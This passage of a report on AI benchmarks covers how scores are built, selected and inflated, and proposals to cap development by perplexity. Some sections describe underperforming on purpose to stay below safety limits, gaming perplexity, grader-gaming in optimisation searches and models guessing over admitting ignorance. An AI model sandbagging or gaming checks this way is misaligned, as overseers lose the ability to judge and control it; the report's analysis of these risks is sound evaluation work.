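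The improvement also depends on the prediction method. It appears with linear methods, which add up weighted factor scores, but not with tree-based methods, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. With tree-based methods, the three factors gave worse predictions than the plain average, raising the squared error by 0.23 in one case and 0.18 in the other. The linear result deserves more weight, because tree-based methods were less accurate than linear ones even with the plain average, and 96 configurations is little data for them. But a gain of under four percentage points that disappears with another method is weak evidence for a second ability.

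Zhu had no outside measure to check the scores against, because a leaderboard contains only test scores. The other eleven tests explained 88% of the variation in GDPval ratings, but those ratings come from AI judges, and the data don't record whether a client accepted any of the work. Artificial Analysis also ran all twelve tests with a single setup, so a model that suits that setup could gain on all of them. When Zhu hid one of the four economic tests, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu says hiding all four together would be a sharper check, but the study did not do this. It would show how well exam-style questions alone predict scores on work tasks.

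### Tests written for each occupation

If GDPval mostly reflects general ability, a test about legal work should predict a model's results on GDPval's legal tasks no better than a science exam does. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026). They had one AI model play workers in 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and write requests those workers might send to a chatbot. A stronger model checked that each request was realistic and answerable. Each occupation's test had 50 requests. An AI judge then compared ten models' answers with those of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

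Within each occupation, models' ranks on the new test and on GDPval had an average correlation of 0.67. In most cases, the occupation tests predicted GDPval performance at least as well as generic benchmarks did, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This modestly supports the idea that the kind of work matters.

With only ten models, we can't conclude much more. In a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 across ten models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than 43 independent samples would, because the same ten models appear in all of them. The occupation tests also use plain text questions, whereas GDPval's tasks require finished files. The tests' clearest advantage is that they are cheaper. Wan and colleagues spent less than $1,000 writing them and estimate, with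 low to medium confidence, that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000.

Their other results look more like a single ability. They built 143 further tests from real chatbot conversations, each covering one work activity. Of these, 37 had a clear leader, and on 35 it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A general factor would produce that pattern, but so would a judge that favors one model's style. The activities differed more in how far apart the models were than in which model led. In a related set of artificial tests, the models differed most on giving colleagues technical guidance and hardly at all on keeping records. For an employer, a tailored test may be most useful for showing whether the choice of model matters for a job.

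### What a single score hides

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each test's difficulty and slope but re-estimate a model's capability using only the tests in one field. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

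Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, for most of their history, Anthropic's models did better in software and worse in mathematics than their general scores would predict. The gap in mathematics had shrunk by May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave it a general ECI of 166, a Math-ECI of 170 and a software index of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher software index, 167. A company choosing a coding model by the general index alone would have picked Astra, the weaker of the two on the software tests. OpenAI nevertheless called Astra the best model for software engineering to date.

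Under Epoch AI's formula, a three-point gap in a field's index corresponds to about 6 percentage points on a test with WeirdML's slope and 16 on one with ARC-AGI's, for scores near the middle of the range. That difference could matter to a buyer, but the gap is uncertain because a field's index can be based on as few as two tests.

Another difference is what models do when they don't know the answer. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. The September figures below come from the firm's review of GPT-6 Astra, and the later ones come from two of its other posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

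| Reported in 2026 | Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| October | Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. If the first guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is more than a quarter of all the answers it gives, while a second model that guesses on 4% of the rest gives only one or two. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but someone who can't check the answers would be far better off with the second. A model could reach a guessing rate of 0% by declining every question, so a low rate isn't enough on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher than GPT-6 Astra's, so guessing doesn't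 reliably decline from one version to the next.

### One ability, or many that improve together?

The general factor describes a pattern in scores without explaining it. Burnham offers two explanations. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in the deep world, a higher score on one test suggests that a model will also do better on a task nobody has tested, while in the contingent world it suggests this only if the developer has also worked on something similar.

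Burnham sees some evidence for the contingent world in the largest pattern that remained after he removed the general factor from his data. This pattern combined strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude, and the five that fitted it worst were all OpenAI's. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. Burnham gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if improvement in one field spread freely to the others. He adds that this spending may also produce broad improvement.

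He suggests testing the two explanations with an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill, to see whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills would be unusual for them. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test when it was released. The leading models' very low first scores fit the contingent world better, although the scoring rule and the harness were partly responsible.

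## How do AI companies use benchmark scores?

AI companies use benchmark scores to guide their research, advertise new models, inform buyers and investors, and judge how dangerous a model might be. A company launching a model wants high scores. But if it has promised extra safeguards for models above some level of ability, it has a reason to prefer low scores on the tests that determine whether those safeguards apply.

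### Guiding research

Developers may run benchmarks throughout development because they are a fairly quick and cheap way to check whether a model is improving, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation. Developers also track *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

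Public tests can also become research goals. Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* summarises an interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI about a coding test that developers had long treated as a "North Star". OpenAI stopped using it after finding that it was saturated and contaminated, and that some of its checks were too narrow. According to Latent Space, which published the interview, Glaese wants the next coding tests to include longer tasks and open-ended design decisions, reward code that is easy to maintain, and track how people use the results. Most of that is harder to score automatically than whether a program passes its checks. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* outlines an interview with Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that trains models after pretraining. He discussed evaluation as a bottleneck, including expert grading and how far to trust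 automated graders.

Companies run many more tests than they publish. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its values aren't comparable with those of the public index because few scores link the two sets of tests. Outsiders can only infer which measures a company uses to decide what to train next.

### What companies put in a launch announcement

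AI companies choose which benchmark scores to report when they launch a model. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose original problems it had paid for, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (62.7% without OpenAI's own harness features). It reported no result on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

Anthropic emphasised paid work in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable 5.2, at high effort, reportedly scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often a model's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, both scored about 21%. Fable's lead is large, but a buyer comparing Fable with Astra would also need to know whether both ran with similar effort settings and tools.

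Each company highlighted a test on which its model did very well. This is normal advertising and doesn't make the scores false, but it makes the tables poor evidence of which model is better overall. If two equally good models each led on 10 of 20 tests, each company could publish a table of 10 accurate results in which its own model always wins. Testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result adds another bias.

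### How few tests the companies share

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four Chinese companies. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they used 231.

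Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school pupils, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

These figures somewhat overstate how hard it is to compare rival chatbots. They give an obscure test used once the same weight as GPQA Diamond, which most readers will see far more often. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio and video, and developers have little reason to run many of the same tests on a speech model and a coding model. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents called model cards, where companies often report more results. For example, Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google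 DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in model cards in 2025.

The study also found that companies describe the same test as measuring different abilities. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but companies presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba variously listed it under following instructions, "post-training" and "text". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing a programming test with a science test.

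The use of GPQA Diamond has moved even further from its original purpose. Its creators wanted questions for experiments on *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on problems they cannot easily check. Developers now use it as evidence of general knowledge or reasoning, although 47% of the questions are about chemistry, 43% about physics and the rest about biology.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for presenting progress. Their data clearly show how companies select benchmarks and change their labels, but they have to infer the motive, which makes no difference to the effect on readers. Some labels may change for more ordinary reasons, since programming problems do require reasoning and different teams write different announcements.

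Companies also write many of the tests. They employed 43.9% of the benchmark authors in the study, while universities employed 39.0%. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, the company share was 64.5%. A company that designs a test can measure something its customers care about, as OpenAI did with GDPval, but it also knows more than its rivals about what the graders reward.

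### Buyers and investors

Buyers rarely have time to test every model on their own work, so published scores can help them draw up a shortlist. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use benchmarks, recorded 76 remarks about problems with existing benchmarks, 35 about areas that needed more benchmarks, and 14 about areas that had enough. These are counts of remarks, not people, and asking about gaps prompts people to mention them. The counts still suggest that practitioners don't accept the scores without question.

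There is less evidence about investors. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that benchmark scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings, and they treat a score as a public signal of a quality that outsiders can't observe. In their model, the score *s* of a system is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where *q* is the system's true quality, ξ is any systematic bias, ε is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. Suppose a model deserves 60 points, and tuning it for the test adds 10. Running the test a hundred times will reduce the noise, but the average will still be about 70. An investor who sees several precise scores may therefore be confident in the wrong number.

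The model assumes that outsiders rely on scores but does not measure how much. Companies publicise record scores heavily, which suggests that these scores help them raise money. But investors also consider revenue and customer growth, and separating the effects would be difficult.

### Judging risk

Several developers have published safety frameworks that describe what they will do if a model becomes capable of serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that these frameworks specify dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about developing or releasing the model. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.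 This test measures uplift, and a company can learn more about the danger from it than from a biology exam.

According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic also used a general score, its internal index, in the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview to track how quickly its models were improving. The published frameworks describe how scores are supposed to affect decisions, but outsiders usually have to infer whether a particular score ever delayed a release.

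In this setting, underestimating a model is the dangerous error. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large an underestimate can be. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, Astra would have fallen well below that threshold with the standard harness and far above it with OpenAI's own features. A careful evaluator has to look for the harness and settings that bring out the most dangerous behaviour, even though a weaker setup would be cheaper and give more convenient results.

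Anthropic has proposed measures that don't depend on test scores. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what a regulator would want to know, but so far the company supplies the numbers itself.

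### A lower score by choice

The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a lower test score to reduce the risk of misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as often.

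The sacrifice was real but limited, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot also published both figures, which let it advertise the ability it had removed and its restraint in removing it. Because Moonshot has published the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), other people could train the model on the missing material.

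### Scores as limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using a measure of ability to decide when developers should stop and wait. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, then

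log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.7, or about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so developers can use perplexity to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would not cross an agreed limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

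OpenAI also published its own measurements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code that had been kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, four years of the earlier progress would take under seven months. The sample is all code from one company, so the acceleration may differ for other kinds of text.

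Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because a company could stay under such a limit and still build a much stronger model by using its computing power more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

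Kaplan replied on 4 December, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI values, the gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A limit on loss would have applied equally to both models, and it would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

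Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, even without any cheating, because it depends on how each company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54, so a limit of 0.68 would stop the second model and allow the first. Davidmanheim warns that a naive comparison would disadvantage Anthropic in this way, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove the problem.

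Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that companies could game perplexity, giving the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler version might give a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the total loss, compared with about 0.7 for an average token. The model's log-perplexity would rise by about 0.13, enough to hide ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

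A company gains on a leaderboard by making ξ, the bias in Esposito and Zhang's formula, as large as possible. Under a limit on development that depends on scores, it gains by making ξ negative, because a strong model then looks weak and the company can keep developing it. Faking a low score is also easier, since a falsely high score on FrontierMath requires the answers or something close to them, while any model can get a question wrong. Private test sets therefore give much less protection against falsely low scores, because a company can make a model perform worse in general without knowing what is on the test.

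An auditor could look for models whose loss is suspiciously high given their benchmark scores, but legitimate reinforcement learning produces the same pattern, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then briefly retrain the model to recover any ability its developer had hidden. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and would catch up quickly once someone relaxed or broke it. They support the proposal anyway, because they expect it to slow development and think companies could improve an imperfect standard over time.

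## What happens to a test when developers train for it?

A benchmark score is informative as long as the models that score well also have the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Training for the test can weaken that link. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

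### Four ways a measure fails

Neither wording explains how the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A score depends on both ability and luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose a developer runs ten equally good versions of a model on GPQA Diamond, where each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will on average be 4.6 points too high.

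*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when scores move into a range where the usual relationship between score and ability no longer holds. Epoch AI's audit suggested that about a third of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath had fatal errors. A model could raise its score to about two-thirds by getting better at mathematics, but beyond that it could gain mainly by matching wrong answers in the key. A rise from 70% to 90% would therefore have been much weaker evidence of better mathematics than a rise from 20% to 40%.

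*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises a score by changing a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automated grader may learn to reward length. A developer can then raise the score by training the model to write longer answers that are no more informative.

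*Adversarial* Goodhart requires two parties with different aims. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena (also called Chatbot Arena), a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Readers of the ranking wanted to know how good the released model was, while Meta wanted a high rank. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) reports that Meta described its entry in its materials as an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. The entry's answers were longer than the released model's and contained more emojis.

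Optimizing for a measure can be wasteful or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that which one happens depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. When very large gaps are common enough (a long-tailed distribution), pushing the measure higher can make the real outcome worse. Training for a benchmark that gives no credit for admitting ignorance also does harm by teaching the model to guess.

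### An example with ten units of effort

Suppose a model's score on a test is the sum of general ability, which is useful everywhere, and test skill, which is useful only on that test. The developer has 10 units of effort, and each unit adds either 1 point of general ability or 3 points of test skill.

A developer rewarded only for the score puts all its effort into test skill. The score rises by 30 points, but the model is no more useful than before. The same effort put into general ability would have raised the score by only 10 points, but all 10 would have reflected an increase in usefulness.

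Now suppose the test's makers switch to fresh private items, on which test skill can add at most 5 points. Those 5 points take 5/3 units of effort, or about 1.7. The developer does best to put the other 8.3 units into general ability, which adds 8.3 points. The score rises by 13.3 points, of which 8.3 are real. The score gain is less than half what it was, but the model is far more useful. A cap of *c* points on test skill leaves a real gain of 10 − *c*/3, so even an imperfect private set can help a lot.

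The rates in this example are invented, and it assumes that they stay constant however much effort the developer spends. It also assumes that the developer is rewarded only for the score, whereas real developers have customers who notice when a model is bad at their work. The most important assumption is that training for the test adds nothing to general ability. Suppose instead that each point of test skill also brings *s* points of general ability. A unit of effort spent on the test then yields 3*s* points of general ability, compared with 1 point from working on it directly. If *s* is 0.1, ten units of effort on the test bring 30 points of test skill and only 3 of general ability. If *s* is above 1/3, training for the test is the better way to build general ability, and rewarding the score does no harm.

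Competition adds to the pressure to train for a test, because a developer that refuses may see its model rank below a worse one that was trained for it. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat this as a game in which the benchmark's designer first chooses the evaluation rules. Developers, whose models' underlying quality is unknown, then decide how much to spend on raising their scores.

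### How training for a test happens

The crudest way to train for a test is to train on its items, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the benchmark's reference solutions from memory (Landgrebe and Smith, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). Leaks can inflate scores. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites accuracy gaps of up to 8% between GSM8K and a newly written equivalent.

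A private set stops this as long as the items stay private. That secrecy weakens if developers can submit entries repeatedly, as contestants did on ARC-AGI-1. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated submission among the ways that information about a test can reach a model. For public tests, developers have to search their training data instead. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can find a paraphrased test item, but it isn't designed to detect new training tasks that teach a narrow skill the test rewards.

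Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) says this isn't malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of practice. The paper studied MMLU, a set of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions, on which newer models seemed to use computing power more efficiently than older ones. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that the two groups followed the same trend after an adjustment for practice. A private set offers little protection, since practice tasks that resemble the public items resemble the private ones too. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think could have learned ARC's colour code without training on a private puzzle.

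Reinforcement learning makes this kind of practice easy to scale. A developer builds an *environment*, meaning a task with automatic scoring, and has the model attempt it many times. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores. If the environments imitate a benchmark, the model gets intensive practice at that kind of task, even when the benchmark's own items are kept secret.

Some score gains require no training. Changing the harness or reasoning effort can change a score enormously, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, which summarises an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, warns that scores can mislead when nobody controls how much computation a model uses to answer. Keeping test items private does not prevent this. If customers get the same harness and settings at a price they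 can afford, the gain is real for them, but it is weak evidence that the model itself is better than a rival tested with a weaker harness or less reasoning effort.

Developers can also report scores selectively whether or not a test's questions are secret. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a handful of companies could test many undisclosed versions of a model on LM Arena and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27. Picking the best of 27 scores favors lucky results and, because the versions differ, whatever style voters like. Arena's users write their own prompts, so there was no fixed set of questions to leak. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

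A model may also learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly, even if nobody intends it to. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a search in which language models write programs for graphics processors, and a new program replaces the old one only if it scores higher under a known set of conditions. The researchers then test the surviving program under a condition that the search never used. No prompt tells the models to game the test, but selecting on the score alone can favour programs that suit only the known conditions. Testing under hidden conditions exposes those programs, but it doesn't help when the grader has the same weakness on every item, such as an AI judge's preference for long answers.

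### Sutskever's hypothesis

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has suggested that training for tests explains part of the gap between models' scores and their economic impact. He made the argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests but could still make strange mistakes. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

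Sutskever said developers use all the data they can get in pretraining, so they don't have to think hard about what to include, but they have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. He thinks researchers who want good results at a model's launch take inspiration for those tasks from the evaluations, often inadvertently. That would do little damage if models applied what they learned widely, but he believes they generalise much worse than people do.

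Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the second practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first.

The analogy shows only that a high score after heavy practice is weaker evidence of ability elsewhere. The second student's result is impressive because it reveals talent that practice can't explain, but the first student may be just as talented and would not lose that talent by practising. Practice can explain a gap in economic impact only if it also took effort away from something more useful, as in the example with ten units, or made the model worse at other things.

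Sutskever presented the idea as a possible explanation, and some of what he said about companies' training teams was second-hand. He also suggested a different explanation, that reinforcement learning itself makes models too narrowly focused. The gap could also have causes unrelated to training, since people need time to check a model's work and reorganise their own around it. Patel pointed out that the remedy depends on the cause. Developers could keep adding more varied environments, or look for a way to train models to apply what they learn in one environment to others.

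Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the argument much further. He expects that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains wouldn't carry over outside the laboratory. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the broadest version of this claim, since models whose FrontierMath scores had risen also proved theorems nobody had proved before. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof can be checked without waiting for real-world results. Reed's argument is more plausible for management or medicine, where the results of a decision may take months to appear.

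### The case for hard targets

Training for a test can be a good way to improve a model if the test is hard and broad enough. Suppose the reward in the earlier example depends on the average of *k* tests, each with its own test skill. A unit of effort spent on one test's skill then raises the average by 3/*k* points, while a unit spent on general ability still raises it by 1. With four or more tests, effort spent on general ability raises the average more. This advantage shrinks if the tests share a format, because the gain from a skill that works on all of them isn't divided by *k*.

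*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies this protection by treating each dataset in a collection as a voter and each model as a candidate. It calculates the fewest datasets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. No efficient method can find this minimum in every case. The researchers could still calculate it exactly for specific collections, so a benchmark's makers shouldn't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to prevent rigging.

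Past benchmarks also suggest that tests can be useful as targets. Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away, because they will start fitting their methods to it if they see the results repeatedly. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years, but ImageNet still supported steady improvement for nearly a decade.

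Hardt's explanation is that models kept roughly the same ranking even when their scores fell. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Other researchers used noisy web data to make a dataset called ImageNot, designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings that contestants could see in more than 100 Kaggle competitions with final rankings based on data used only once, and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

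So researchers who switched to the top-scoring method on ImageNet usually got a better method, even if its score was inflated. This matters because researchers justify new methods largely by beating the previous best score, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), following Hardt, calls the "iron rule" of machine learning.

Hardt doesn't think rankings of language models will necessarily be as reliable as ImageNet's. ImageNet's competitors worked from a common training set, whereas language-model developers choose their own data and rarely disclose it. A ranking stays the same if every model gains equally from practice, but if one gains 30 points and another gains 10, the first can come out ahead even if it is really 15 points worse. Rankings based on many tests are also less stable, because adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

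Some evidence suggests that competition still spreads effort in useful directions. Using data from LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that developers improve more in categories where they lag behind competitors, while keeping some of their particular strengths. Part of that catching up could be chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, and developers may be improving on Arena by training for it. But use on OpenRouter has become more diverse, which is hard to explain if competition is making all the models interchangeable.

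### What would settle the disagreement

Sutskever's hypothesis implies that *s*, the general ability gained with each point of test skill, is small, whereas the case for hard targets depends on *s* being large. A developer could estimate *s* by extending the two-model comparison suggested for ARC-AGI-2. It would train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on environments built to resemble a benchmark and the other on a varied mix of tasks. Evaluators would then compare the copies on new items from that benchmark, unfamiliar kinds of test, and real assignments judged by the clients who set them.

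Both views predict that the first copy will do better on the fresh items, so that result alone wouldn't show which is right. If Sutskever is right, the first copy's advantage should disappear or reverse on the unfamiliar tests and the assignments. If hard targets build general skill, it should do at least as well on them as the copy with varied training. Correlations between published benchmarks can't replace this experiment, because they would be high in both Burnham's "deep" world and his "contingent" one.

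Academic researchers can run small versions of this experiment with open models, but the answer may change with a model's size and with how varied its earlier training was. Only the developers have the training records and computing power to run it on the leading models. If companies disclosed only the date they began training for a particular benchmark, outsiders could check whether those companies' models then started improving faster than rivals' models at related paid work, or only at the benchmark.

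## How much have scores been inflated by training for the test?

AI developers rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders usually can't measure directly how much the training data overlap with the tests and have to infer inflation from the scores. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most language models have no public figures on this overlap.

Figures on the overlap between training data and test items would still miss some of the training for tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose pretraining documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark items. Software turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 being the closest possible match. Even the top-ranked documents reached only about 0.5, so a developer can select data with the tests in mind while including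 few, if any, of the test items.

Rising scores don't show how much training for the test has inflated them either. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Scores often fell when a harder benchmark replaced an old one. They suggest that contamination may have inflated the old scores, or that the new benchmark may be more difficult. Since people design new benchmarks to be difficult, such a fall is poor evidence of inflation. Measuring inflation requires a comparison in which difficulty stays the same.

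### Tests that developers report and tests they don't

Ho and colleagues made one such comparison using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated each model's capability from nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a result, then again from ten on which none of them had. All 19 benchmarks date from 2024 or later, which keeps the two groups similar in difficulty. If developers train for the benchmarks they publish results on, models should look more capable on the first group.

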